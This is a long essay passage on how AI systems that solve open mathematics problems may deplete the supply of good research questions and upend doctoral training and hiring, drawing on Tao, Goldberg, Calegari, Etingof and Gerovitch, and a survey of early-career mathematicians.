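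### What makes a question good

Anyone can ask a mathematical question that nobody can answer. In a Mastodon thread on 8 September, Tao gives the example of finding the digit of pi in position 10^(10^10). Changing the number produces a million more such questions, but the answer to each is a single digit that helps with nothing else. Tao writes that the vast majority of possible problems are not worth attention because they show no sign of leading to further insights or connections, or because they are too easy or too far beyond known techniques for anyone to learn from trying.

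A good question, by contrast, is only just within reach, requires somebody to invent a method, and leads to further questions once answered. In *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, a New York Times interview reprinted in The Star, Mohammed Abouzaid says that mathematicians tend to judge a solved problem by the questions that arise from it. He says they can even be disappointed when a conjecture turns out in a way that leaves nothing to investigate.

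Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, gives an example from his own life. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6.

With cubes in place of squares, the sum is about 1.202, and Euler found no similar formula for it. Calegari has wanted to know what this number is since he was 15. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that it is irrational, meaning it is not a fraction of two whole numbers. Mathematicians had expected this, and Calegari says the proof, rather than its conclusion, has inspired him for more than 30 years because it hints at an undiscovered connection between certain functions and arithmetic. A machine that returned only the word "irrational" and a Lean certificate would have given him the conclusion without those hints.

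Even great mathematicians can misjudge a question. In 1816 Gauss wrote that Fermat's Last Theorem held little interest for him, because he could easily make up many similar statements that nobody could prove or refute. Later attempts to prove it helped build algebraic number theory, which an OpenAI model used in May to refute the unit distance conjecture.

### Whether people will keep the task of asking

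Abouzaid places creativity early in research. He told the New York Times that the key step is often to identify the big motivating question and the direction from which to approach it. His colleague Lauren Williams of Harvard University divides research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and solving those. She considers all three essential, but First Proof, the project she runs with Abouzaid and others, tests AI only on solving the small questions.

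First Proof began in February 2026 with ten questions from its authors' unpublished research. The authors posted the answers online in encrypted form, so no model could find them and nobody could claim they had been changed later. They left out questions that needed a picture, because models were bad at visual reasoning, and questions whose answers would take more than five pages. These choices favored the models, yet the best public systems still struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. On Williams's question, one response looped endlessly, announcing a final solution and then changing it, and another answered a slightly different question.

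Tao recalls that the public response to the challenge was chaotic, with many more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check. In June, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved several of the challenges. In the later round that Tao cites in his August essay, the systems together solved seven of the ten problems.

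Within months, AI had become good at the part of research that First Proof measures. The project provides no evidence about the rest. Williams explains that the answer to a small, well-defined question can be marked right or wrong, but that a big question or a framework would be much harder to evaluate. This may also partly explain why models are weak at posing questions, since a company cannot easily train a model on a task that nobody knows how to score.

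Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, is more confident. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, he says mathematicians will never be obsolete "because an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". He means questions that drive a theory, not the follow-up questions that chatbots offer after an answer. He says mathematicians find them by starting from a problem that is too hard and looking for a "baby step" question that might shed some light on it. There may be 30 such steps over 20 or 30 years. Perhaps nine guesses in ten turn out to be dumb, but a dumb guess at least eliminates an approach, and occasionally there is a guess that nobody can rule out.

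This account doesn't justify the word "never", because guessing often and keeping the few guesses that survive sounds like something a machine could do. The interview is also dated. Ono gave it while he and others were writing the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult test problems, and he thought most of the problems in the three easier tiers were still too hard for AI. He hoped that AI might help prove something close to the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis itself.

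One of Ono's own discoveries began with a computer. The computer pointed to a link between the primes and partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum. Ono and his colleagues then proved that infinitely many formulas of this kind detect primes. One of them is simple enough to check by hand. Let A(n) be the sum of the divisors of n. To find B(n), list the ways of writing n as a sum that uses exactly two different numbers, multiply how often each of the two occurs, and add up the results. Then for n of at least 2,

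(n² − 3n + 2) · A(n) = 8 · B(n)

exactly when n is prime. For n = 5, the sums are 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1 and 2+1+1+1. They contribute 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the right side is 72. The left side is 12 × 6, also 72. For n = 4, which is not prime, the two sides are 42 and 24.

The computer supplied the pattern, and Ono recognized that it was worth pursuing. Burtsev and colleagues describe the same division of labor in other cases. A program called Graffiti found patterns in networks that later proved useful in chemistry, and the Ramanujan Machine proposed surprisingly simple formulas for mathematical constants. In 2022, researchers using AI to analyze a large collection of elliptic curves noticed that some of the curves' properties vary in wavelike bands, which they named murmurations after the movements of starling flocks. But most machine-made conjectures are trivial, already known or false,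 and experts still pick out the few worth pursuing.

Burtsev and colleagues think current systems lack "taste", by which they mean a sense of where a question comes from, what makes it timely and how it fits into its field. They suggest that AI could still help rank questions by criteria that researchers choose, or look for gaps in the literature and propose conjectures to fill them. To test such a ranking, researchers could give a model only the mathematics published before 1990, ask which open questions of that year would lead to the most new work, and compare its choices with what happened. The test would reward fashionable questions along with deep ones, but it would at least measure how well a model picks questions, which First Proof does not. If Timothy Gowers is right that AI may come to build theories, it will probably learn to ask good questions too.

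A good question for a machine may be a poor one for people, though. Which problems are "just within reach" depends on who is trying to solve them, and a model that ranked problems by how much it would learn from them might choose ones that no person could follow. People will probably always decide which questions interest them, but that may be a small role. Ono himself says that few people can ask questions that drive a theory, so even if he is right about AI, his argument supports a role for a few exceptional mathematicians more than for the profession as a whole.

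The idea that people will ask questions while machines answer them also has a problem. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. He rejects the picture in which outsiders tell mathematicians what they want to know and get back an answer without an explanation. If he is right, the same applies to mathematicians who receive unexplained answers from AI, and they would become worse at asking questions.

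### How good problems could run out

Tao developed this thought into an argument about the supply of good questions, mostly in Mastodon posts between 3 and 10 September. The argument starts with famous problems. "These questions are lighthouses," he told the New York Times, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that they "attract the efforts of human scientists". A famous problem gives people with different skills a reason to work near one another and read one another's papers.

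Most of the value of solving a problem comes from what mathematicians develop along the way. On 10 September, Tao wrote that mathematicians need a child's playfulness as well as an adult's discipline. To impress other adults, including those who pay for research, they talk mainly about serious goals such as solving a designated problem. He calls this a "polite fiction". It did little harm while only people solved problems, because they had to wander and play to reach the goal. Someone can now aim an AI system straight at the goal, and the system has no incentive to wander. The problem gets solved, but without the "new targets located" along the way. Fitzgerald quotes the New Yorker, which calls this a "decoupling" of problem-solving and insight.

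Solving a famous problem also changes what other mathematicians do. Someone who might have spent five years building a method to attack it can no longer be first, and she will find it harder to persuade a journal or a funder that the method matters. So she may never build it, even if it would have been more useful than the answer.

Finding replacements also becomes harder. Mathematicians can often recognize a promising problem because standard methods solve similar problems but fail on it. Tao argues that AI has "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, so difficulty no longer helps people find promising problems. A new boundary between what AI can and cannot solve would help, but he sees no clear one because the technology changes quickly and AI companies do not disclose their failures. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model attempted for the October release without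 a result to report would be a good start toward drawing the boundary Tao wants.

Experts cannot easily draw that map themselves. Ono recalls that mathematicians at the FrontierMath meeting were not very good at predicting which problems had been hard for AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a related collection of open problems, chosen because they probably lie beyond current techniques and need substantial new ideas, though it does not guarantee this.

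Finally, Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising problems with one another. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor, and he concludes that even a rumor can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its potential. If so, researchers have a reason to keep their best ideas secret, which would reverse centuries of open science.

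Tao says that AI companies are mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Although he knows the number of possible questions is infinite, he compares the situation to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water.

Suppose there are 100 good problems, and each solution leads on average to r new ones. If r is 0.5, the first 100 solutions lead to 50 new problems, those lead to 25, and so on, so mathematicians run out after solving about 200. If r is 0.9, they run out after about 1,000. If r is 1 or more, they never run out. Tao is in effect claiming that AI lowers r, because a solution that nobody understands leads to fewer new questions. Even if r is above 1, very fast solving could cause a long shortage, because a good problem may take years to emerge from an earlier solution.

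There is good evidence that people and machines are using up the existing stock of open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, had cataloged nearly 1,000 of them by August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 had changed from "open" to "solved" in the previous 20 months, some only because people had found or verified old proofs. Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly, which shows how much care it can take to pose a usable question. The December count of famous open problems, about a third of which were solved within six months, is further evidence that the stock is shrinking. Calegari quotes the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin as saying that OpenAI's October release claimed to prove every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career.

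None of this measures r. Nobody has counted how many good questions the AI results of 2026 have produced, and it may be years before anyone can. Individual cases give some idea.

### Tao's Navier–Stokes example

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao chose Navier–Stokes as his example of a problem that he thought AI could spoil as a source of further advances. *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (Tao, 2026), a reprint of his six-part thread on the website eChai, describes how this might happen. According to the site's summary, a company uses an autonomous system with enormous computing power to carry out the whole search internally, and keeps the process from the public. This would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics.

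Much of this soon came true, since OpenAI ran the search internally. But it also published a long paper, and people can discuss the ideas of the collapsing vortex and the ripples. New work followed too, including the proof that the method needs an outside force and Alpöge and Buckmaster's blow-up without one.

So far, Navier–Stokes has remained a better source of new work than Tao feared, but the follow-up work is only weak evidence against his argument. Alpöge and Buckmaster started working on the problem before OpenAI did, they used AI heavily, and the unforced question was an old one that OpenAI's proof had left open. Tao worries about losing questions and methods that people would otherwise have discovered over the next decade. If he is right, the loss will be gradual and hard to see, because nobody will know what would have been discovered.

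### The Hadamard matrices

The Hadamard matrices that Alpöge posted in August, as bare strings of plus and minus signs, fit Tao's scenario better. The size of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4.

To see why, take any three rows of an array with n columns, where n is more than 2. Reversing every sign in a column doesn't change where two rows agree, so one can reverse columns to make the first row all +1s. The other two rows now divide the columns into four types: ++, +−, −+ and −−. By definition, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so "++ or +−" covers n/2 columns, and so do "++ or −+" and "++ or −−". The types +−, −+ and −− are therefore equally common. Since −+ and −− together fill the other n/2 columns, each of the four types has n/4 columns, so n is a multiple of 4.

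The Hadamard conjecture is that every multiple of 4 is possible. People working on it have found constructions that each cover infinitely many sizes. In 1867 James Joseph Sylvester showed how to double the size of any Hadamard matrix H by arranging four copies of it, one with its signs reversed:

| | |
| --- | --- |
| H | H |
| H | −H |

Starting from size 2, this gives sizes 4, 8, 16 and so on, but never 12. In 1933 Raymond Paley connected the puzzle about signs with number theory by finding a construction that uses the remainders of square numbers when divided by a prime p. It gives size p + 1 whenever p is 3 more than a multiple of 4, so p = 11 gives size 12.

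Alpöge's arrays came without an idea of this kind. They are useful beyond their own sizes, because Sylvester's doubling turns each into an endless series of larger ones. But without the derivation, which Anthropic withheld, they don't show how to construct an array of the next missing size. People who had hoped to find a construction for the solved sizes lost part of their reason to look. When Geordie Williamson spoke of weedkiller over the whole garden of mathematics, he expressed the same fear as Tao, that something has stopped new things from growing.

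It is unclear how much of the damage came from AI and how much from Anthropic's secrecy. If the model's reasoning contained a construction like Paley's, publishing it would have given mathematicians a new method and probably new questions. If the model succeeded by a huge search, the logs might have disappointed everyone, but people would at least know that the problem still needed an idea. Without the logs, they can only study the arrays for patterns. The case is good evidence that an unexplained answer can discourage people, but weaker evidence that AI answers must be unexplained.

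### Whether an infinite subject can run short of questions

By October, Tao was putting more emphasis on the problems that remained unsolved. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) introduces the slides of a public lecture he gave at Caltech on 9 October. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof" and changed it significantly after the events of the autumn. On the slides, he writes that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. He expects the frontier to keep expanding forever because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty.

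A version of this follows from the 1970 theorem that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. Any computer program that never gives a wrong answer must leave infinitely many of these equations undecided. If it left only finitely many, someone could add a table of the missing answers and get a program that decides every equation, which is impossible. An AI system is a program too, so mathematics will never run out of questions for it. Ono calls the 1970 theorem "quite reaffirming for mathematics" because it shows how complicated numbers are.

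The proof guarantees a vast number of unanswered questions, but most of them may be as dull as a distant digit of pi, so it doesn't refute Tao's September argument. Tao had already granted then that problems too hard for AI "certainly still exist". In his October slides he is more hopeful about the frontier, but he still warns that solving problems for their own sake is harming mathematics. The two positions are compatible if the remaining questions are plentiful but harder for people to find and use.

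In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, predicts that AI solutions will dominate mathematics for about 20 years, in what she calls a "mop up" of problems that yield to a system that has read everything. She worries about where doctoral students will find suitable problems during that time. Afterward, she thinks, progress will depend on new human ideas. She says she doesn't believe AI will ever be able to introduce such ideas, but she also didn't believe it could solve major problems until she saw it happen at the end of July.

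Calegari objects that solving a field's central problems doesn't finish the field. He calls those problems "the most natural boundaries of our understanding", so crossing them is a first step into new territory. He compares believing that AI could "solve number theory" to believing that the periodic table solved chemistry. He is also somewhat reassured about his own area, because he thinks OpenAI's October release made little progress on the main problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of proposed links between number theory and other fields.

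His historical example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a complete collection of symmetries, and the simple ones are those that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as primes cannot be factored. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a program to list all the finite ones. He declared the list complete in 1983, but one case took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith another two decades. Good questions remained after the classification. John Conway's favorite was why the Monster, the largest exceptional group, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, exists at all.

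But Calegari also admits that interest in the subject fell after the classification. With the famous problem gone, most mathematicians went elsewhere, even though there was plenty left to do. This is close to what Tao fears, and it happened without any AI. It suggests that good questions can go unasked because too few people are left to ask them. Calegari thinks mathematicians should return to the old paths that AI has bypassed and refuse to call a subject finished. He points to Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who set out to write a revised proof of the classification. He also hopes AI will get mathematicians past the first natural conjecture they cannot prove, so they can work on the deeper mysteries behind it. That would raise r in the arithmetic above.

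### Keeping some problems for people

Tao's boldest remedy, which Lausson reported on 4 September, is to declare certain categories of problems off limits to AI. Chess has a similar rule. Engines have been stronger than people for decades, but tournaments still flourish because organizers forbid players to consult them. Such a ban would be harder to enforce in mathematics, because a chess game takes place in one room over a few hours, while a mathematician may work on a problem at home with a laptop for years.

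Nobody could reliably enforce Tao's proposal against individuals. Goldberg reports that a single prompt can now solve some difficult problems, including ones she had tried without success. Anyone with access to a strong model could therefore break the rule, rewrite the proof and present it as their own. Goldberg proposes that journals refuse papers in which AI made major contributions, but she acknowledges that this has the same weakness, since it gives authors a reason to lie.

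The companies are few and easier to watch, and OpenAI might well agree to leave a list of problems alone. But every major company would have to agree, and any company that defected would get the publicity. A defector could also use a public list of protected problems to see which ones mathematicians care about most. According to Tao, a rumor was enough to start the race in September.

Goldberg doubts that a ban would be right even if it worked. She finds it implausible that mathematicians could or should resolve not to use a useful technology. She sees "no advantage in holding back truth" and thinks mathematicians don't need to be coddled. Her argument is a strong objection to concealing an answer that somebody already has, but a weaker one to asking people not to look for an answer yet, particularly when nobody outside mathematics urgently needs it, as with Navier–Stokes.

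Small voluntary agreements are more practical. Before joining a problem-solving project, Goldberg checks that her co-authors don't plan to send the research question to a language model. She presents this as a personal preference, and it works because the people involved know one another. A supervisor and a student could do the same, but they could not stop a stranger from solving their problem. To prevent that, they would have to keep the problem secret, which Tao wants to avoid.

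A gentler remedy is to keep a problem on the list after AI has answered it, marked as needing analysis. The people who maintain a list can add this label themselves, so nobody has to enforce it. Newcomers would then know that a bare answer, such as a Hadamard matrix, still leaves something to discover. Such a label might have helped group theory in the 1980s. An online record of AI contributions to Erdős's problems has a similar category for claimed solutions "pending assessment". Tao wrote that this category used to hold one or two solutions at a time and grew to nearly twenty after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even with a label, people will need time and some prospect of credit to do the analysis.

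## How mathematicians are trained and hired

Credit matters most to people who do not yet have a permanent job. A doctoral student who spends a year explaining an AI proof may finish with nothing that a hiring committee counts, which is a smaller problem for a professor.

### The usual path

*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) describes the typical five-year doctorate. Students spend about two years on courses, reading and exams, then another two researching one or a few problems. Writing up the proof in full takes roughly nine months. They then defend the thesis in a talk, which is usually easy because the adviser has already judged the work good enough. The vast majority of graduates never become tenured professors. Those who try usually take one or more temporary research jobs (postdocs) and then apply for tenure-track posts, which can become permanent. At each stage,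 committees compare candidates largely by their papers and letters of recommendation.

A lot depends on a student's first problem, which has to be open, because a thesis must contain something new, but modest enough for a beginner. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs this autumn for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. One respondent's first problem came from an older student, who needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general case of his previous paper. The respondent learned a lot from the work and gained a first publication and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent thinks the task would not be hard for AI.

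### One student's problem

Suppose Maria is a third-year student whose adviser has proved a formula for networks that can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing. He asks her whether a similar formula holds for networks on the surface of a doughnut.

Before AI, Maria might have started by copying her adviser's argument, which fails when a loop of the network runs around the hole. She would have drawn small examples, found that two kinds of loop cause the failure, and spent three months on an idea that handles only one kind. She would then have cut the surface open along a loop, flattened it and worked out how to correct the formula. After two years she would have had a paper of modest importance. She would also have learned to notice where an argument relies on flatness, to test a guess on small cases and to give up on an idea. The idea that failed might well have led to her next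 problem.

Now suppose a model can solve the problem in an hour. If a stranger gives it the problem first and posts the proof, Maria's result is no longer new, and her partial work does little for her career. One survey respondent writes that partial results have become impossible to publish, since somebody may quickly publish the full solution. This hurts students most, because they often have only partial results.

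If Maria asks the model herself, she has a correct paper in her third year and can still study the proof, but she has skipped the two years of work. Another respondent compares this to crossing a solid bridge between two mountain peaks without ever touching the valley below.

Maria could also ignore the model and do everything herself. She would acquire the ability, but her paper would no longer show that she has it. Suppose that before AI, 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones managed to publish a paper like hers. If a committee initially thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, seeing such a paper should raise its estimate that she is strong from 50% to 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. With AI, perhaps 95% of strong candidates and 90% of weak ones have such a paper. The estimate then rises only to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, so the committee learns almost nothing. A Lean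 proof would not help, because it verifies the theorem, not the author's ability. In a column in the Taipei Times, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University says AI has "called the bluff" of a system that rewarded people with publications when the real product was shared understanding.

Students can see all this, but acting on it alone is hard. One respondent avoids AI to learn to solve problems, and sees other students who use it publish more. Another would happily follow a field-wide agreement to use very little AI, but feels pressure to keep up without one.

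AI could also train Maria better than her adviser does. Respondents to the survey say that they get stuck less often, and that they understand papers faster because they no longer wait for a meeting to ask a question. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), a guide for young mathematicians, proposes that they use AI "in order to know more mathematics". A student who asked for a hint about loops around the hole would be following that principle. So far, though, the job market has rewarded answers, and a student who works from hints takes longer to reach them.

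Her adviser could look for a harder problem, but he would have to guess what models will be able to do by the time she graduates. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that fellows of the Royal Society wrote in September that the leading models had gone in three months from the level of a strong student to solving multiple open questions. Suitable problems are also harder to find. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) describes a summer research program for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, whose organizers find projects by screening every new preprint in combinatorics. It says the quantity and nature of the preprints are changing so dramatically that the organizers may soon have to reconsider this method. Problems also traditionally come from the lists of open questions at the end of papers, but one survey respondent says that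 authors can no longer safely include such a list.

### Goldberg's argument and Litt's warning

Goldberg thinks the combination of AI and the way mathematicians judge one another could damage mathematics for decades. Powerful tools would be welcome if mathematicians judged one another by understanding, but they go by the open problems people have solved. The combination may leave no room for the young people who would otherwise lead the subject in 20 years, which is roughly when she expects AI to finish the problems within its reach.

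In her account, next month's model can probably do in minutes whatever a student could do in four years of hard thought. The deep problems that AI cannot yet approach are likely to take decades, and no student can wait that long for a first result. Tenured mathematicians can carry on as before, she says, but many young people are leaving, and she doesn't blame them. She says that when mathematics needs new human ideas again, nobody will have had the long training it takes to produce them.

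The last step of Goldberg's argument is the least secure, because it relies on her belief that AI will never produce such ideas itself. She answers that research exists to advance human understanding, so people with these skills will be necessary anyway. There is a better objection to the earlier step, which is that a problem doesn't have to be unsolved to train somebody. Maria could learn much the same things by working on her doughnut without looking at the finished proof, but under the present rules she couldn't get a job that way. Goldberg's argument is therefore mainly a case for changing the rules, which mathematicians are able to do. As Calegari points out, they have far more control over whom they hire and how they train students than over trillion-dollar companies.

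At OpenAI's August meeting, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" about how badly things could go if mathematicians do nothing. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* quotes the talk, in which Litt accepts for the sake of argument that AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics, then tells a story in which progress stalls anyway. He says this is "not a prediction". According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, he sees a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost" because a flood of AI research has removed the incentive to keep it. He told the Post that he thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely, but that mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

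Such a loss would be hard to see at first. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, cites a National Science Foundation count of about 2,000 American doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. If that number halved and a mathematician's career lasted 35 years, then after ten years the country would be missing five years' worth of graduates out of 35, or about 14% of its experts. Departments would be older but still look busy. Rebuilding would be slow because there would also be fewer mathematicians to teach new ones.

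Koberda fears a break in training from which a culture of human mathematics could not recover, and says he sometimes lies awake worrying about it. Kontorovich thinks this is less likely, because many universities would have to make the same mistake at once. If only some close their mathematics departments, he expects the others to do better over time and people to notice. Koberda answers that a lot depends on "not everyone at the same time", and that the decades it takes to see the consequences may be long enough for the break to happen. Koberda's argument is stronger, because universities face similar budgets, listen to the same sales pitches and copy one another, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

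### What early-career researchers say

In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, interprets this as a sign that the field is dying.

The survey supports only tentative conclusions. Its three organizers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), call it an informal temperature check. They spread it through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. It also counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% the same as someone who has decided to quit. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and the mood may have changed since.

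The survey measures intentions. The number of applications and advertised posts would be a better test, but the first round of graduate admissions and hiring since the September announcement is still under way. It is too early to know how many students have stayed away or how many posts universities have cut.

In their written comments, many respondents worry less about AI itself than about not knowing how committees will judge them. One expects that getting a job will require dozens of papers that the applicant doesn't fully understand. Another predicts "a big class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Among respondents who said how they pay for an AI subscription, 62% cover at least part of the cost themselves.

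Several respondents say AI is damaging the relationships that students learn from. One research group had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way and described its progress to a visiting graduate student, who afterward sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Several professors have sent another respondent AI proofs to check, and the respondent found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker". A third has noticed professors telling students who had asked for human mentoring to use AI instead.

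Respondents' opinions vary. One is relieved and hopes AI will end the pressure to publish constantly. Another never cared much about being first: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Respondents often complain that the advice comes from people with nothing at stake. One suspects that tenured professors lead the talk of "proof digestion" (explaining and absorbing finished proofs) because they wonder what they will do next.

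Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He had once said that mathematicians would never be obsolete, but he had since left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told the students they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". They responded angrily, and he couldn't get through a slide without more questions.

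Álvaro Lozano-Robledo has tried to persuade students to stay, saying in a video that it would be paradoxical not to want to join a field during a scientific revolution. An anonymous doctoral student replied that this completely misses the point of why they do mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Lozano-Robledo repeats his warning that the field is about to lose "an entire generation of mathematicians". He argues that nobody is in charge of mathematics, so those who see it heading for disaster have a great role in changing its course. That would be hard for people on two-year contracts, because they have no vote on hiring committees.

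### What Etingof and Gerovitch propose

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT have the most detailed plan. They write that for centuries mathematics had an "ownership culture", in which people competed to be first and built careers on the credit. They think this cannot last if AI does most of the hard work. They want committees to look instead for what they call intellectual agency, which includes broad and deep knowledge, sound judgment, independent vision and the ability to communicate.

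To find it, committees would rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations. Recommendation letters would still matter, but their writers should know the candidate well. A theorem proved with heavy AI help would count the same as one proved without, because the committee is assessing the mathematician, not where the theorem came from. Maria would gain nothing by hiding her use of a model, because she would have to answer questions about loops around the hole however she came to understand them.

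According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), Max Weinreich has proposed that departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and value AI-free papers more highly in promotion. This would protect people who want to work without AI, but a committee has no means of checking whether a candidate used it at home. It is also unclear whether a paper would count as AI-free if it cited a theorem that AI had proved.

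Etingof and Gerovitch would change training to match their hiring criteria. Students would specialize later, publish with less hurry, and spend more time in seminars and reading groups and at the blackboard. They would still solve problems, but more for practice than to produce results, with AI giving hints instead of solutions. Supervised written tests would remain, with oral exams added. The thesis "need not contain the first proof of anything", because its originality could lie in a question, a method or a connection. This would avoid Goldberg's difficulty, since a student could write a thesis about a theorem that a model had already proved.

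Calegari wants more breadth too. He has been distressed by how often mathematicians at all levels cannot explain to someone even slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. He thinks people who explore what AI's solutions have bypassed should be rewarded with job offers.

Etingof and Gerovitch also propose a small research lab, led by a faculty member, for students who share a background.

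1. The group meets and thinks about a problem together while the students take notes.
2. The leader gives the notes to an AI model and asks for a response.
3. The group studies and checks the response, with different students taking different parts.
4. They write the resulting ideas into a shared document and keep revising it with comments from one another, the leader and AI.

They would judge the lab by how much its members grow as well as by the mathematics it produces. Sensibly, the members would do their own thinking before seeing the model's answer. But an afternoon of brainstorming is a short substitute for Maria's two years, and a hurried leader could easily shorten it further.

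In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) suggests normally keeping timed qualifying exams free of AI and letting thesis committees decide what students may use in research. He also suggests exam tasks that test judgment, such as finding the flaw in a proof or supplying a missing condition. For example, an examiner might claim that every continuous function on an interval reaches a largest value. This is false for f(x) = x on 0 < x < 1, which gets as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches it. A student who has memorized the correct theorem will say that the interval must include its endpoints. To test whether the student also understands the theorem, the examiner can then ask where the proof uses the endpoints and whether including just one of them would be enough. It would not, since f(x) = x still has no largest value if one adds only 0.

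It is harder to decide when students should use AI outside exams. Kontorovich compares having a model do one's homework to driving a forklift into a gym to lift the weights. He thinks students usually know when they are cheating themselves. Koberda suggests that recognizing this is a skill that comes with training, and Kontorovich concedes the point.

### Tao's Harvard lecture

Tao has reached a similar position on judging people. In his "Math 2.0" lecture at Harvard on 16 November, part of an event for his new book, he set out ways for AI to support human understanding instead of bypassing it. Lausson (2026), in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*, reports that Tao wants mathematicians to judge their peers at the board instead of by the number of problems they have solved. Harvard FAS's account of the evening omits this, but the proposal follows naturally from his August rule that authors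 should publish only what they could explain in an expert talk.

He also suggested that AI makes new kinds of research possible. Mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems at once and see how often it works, much as doctors test a drug on many patients instead of relying on single cases. At present, he joked, "you need a thousand grad students for that".

Lauren Williams asked Tao how students should use AI. He advised them to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get the job done. He hands over most of his coding and literature searches to AI but keeps the mathematics for himself. This advice is easier for Tao to follow because he already has the skills he wants to keep. A student has to decide which skills to acquire before knowing which ones a mathematician will need.

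### Whether judging at the board would work

Oral exams for doctoral students would take little time. If three professors questioned each of America's roughly 2,000 graduates a year for two hours, the exams would take 12,000 hours of faculty time, or about six years of full-time work for one person, shared among all the country's math departments. Most of these students already defend a thesis, so the main change would be to make the defense a real test.

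Hiring is a bigger problem. Suppose 400 people apply for one post and two professors talk to each applicant for an hour. That takes 800 hours of professors' time, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person, and every other department those people applied to would have to do the same. Committees avoid this by using papers and letters to choose a few candidates to interview. Judging candidates at the board could improve the final choice, but it does not replace papers as the first filter. Kontorovich says a few minutes of a job talk are enough to expose somebody who hasn't done the work. He is probably right, but exposing a fraud is much easier than choosing among 50 honest candidates. Departments could share the interviews, but that would give a few interviewers great power over who enters the profession.

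Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to that for a new proof. This would scale better, because committees could read such explanations in their own time, as they read papers. AI still explains proofs poorly, and Tao told his Harvard audience that it "cannot write a good textbook". But once AI can explain proofs well, a written explanation will be as weak a sign of its author's ability as Maria's paper is now.

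Oral judgment may also favor people who are already well connected. A recommendation letter based on long personal contact is easiest to get at a rich department with famous professors. Koberda worries that a handful of people could become the judges of "taste", which is a vague quality, and that committees might reward eloquent native speakers. Kontorovich adds that they might also reward confidence, attractiveness and social ease. Neither has a full solution. Koberda suggests clear standards and several evaluators. Kontorovich expects departments that hire people for the right accent to fall in the rankings eventually, but that would not help the candidates they reject before then.

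Judging mathematicians by their papers was never perfectly fair, but it gave outsiders a chance. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. Experts accepted the paper within weeks, and he was soon a full professor. If committees had judged only by talks and conversation, he would have needed an invitation first. Papers are losing this advantage anyway, as strangers send experts large numbers of AI proofs. A fair oral system would need a way for unknown people to ask for a hearing, such as exams open to anyone.

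Even a good hiring system depends on funding for posts, and mathematicians don't control most of that money. One survey respondent imagines an administrator choosing between a postdoc and AI computing that costs a twentieth as much per year, and has no faith that the administrator will choose well. Another doubts that anyone will pay for proof digestion on a large scale. Funders can count papers and solved problems, but they have no comparable measure of how well a community understands something.

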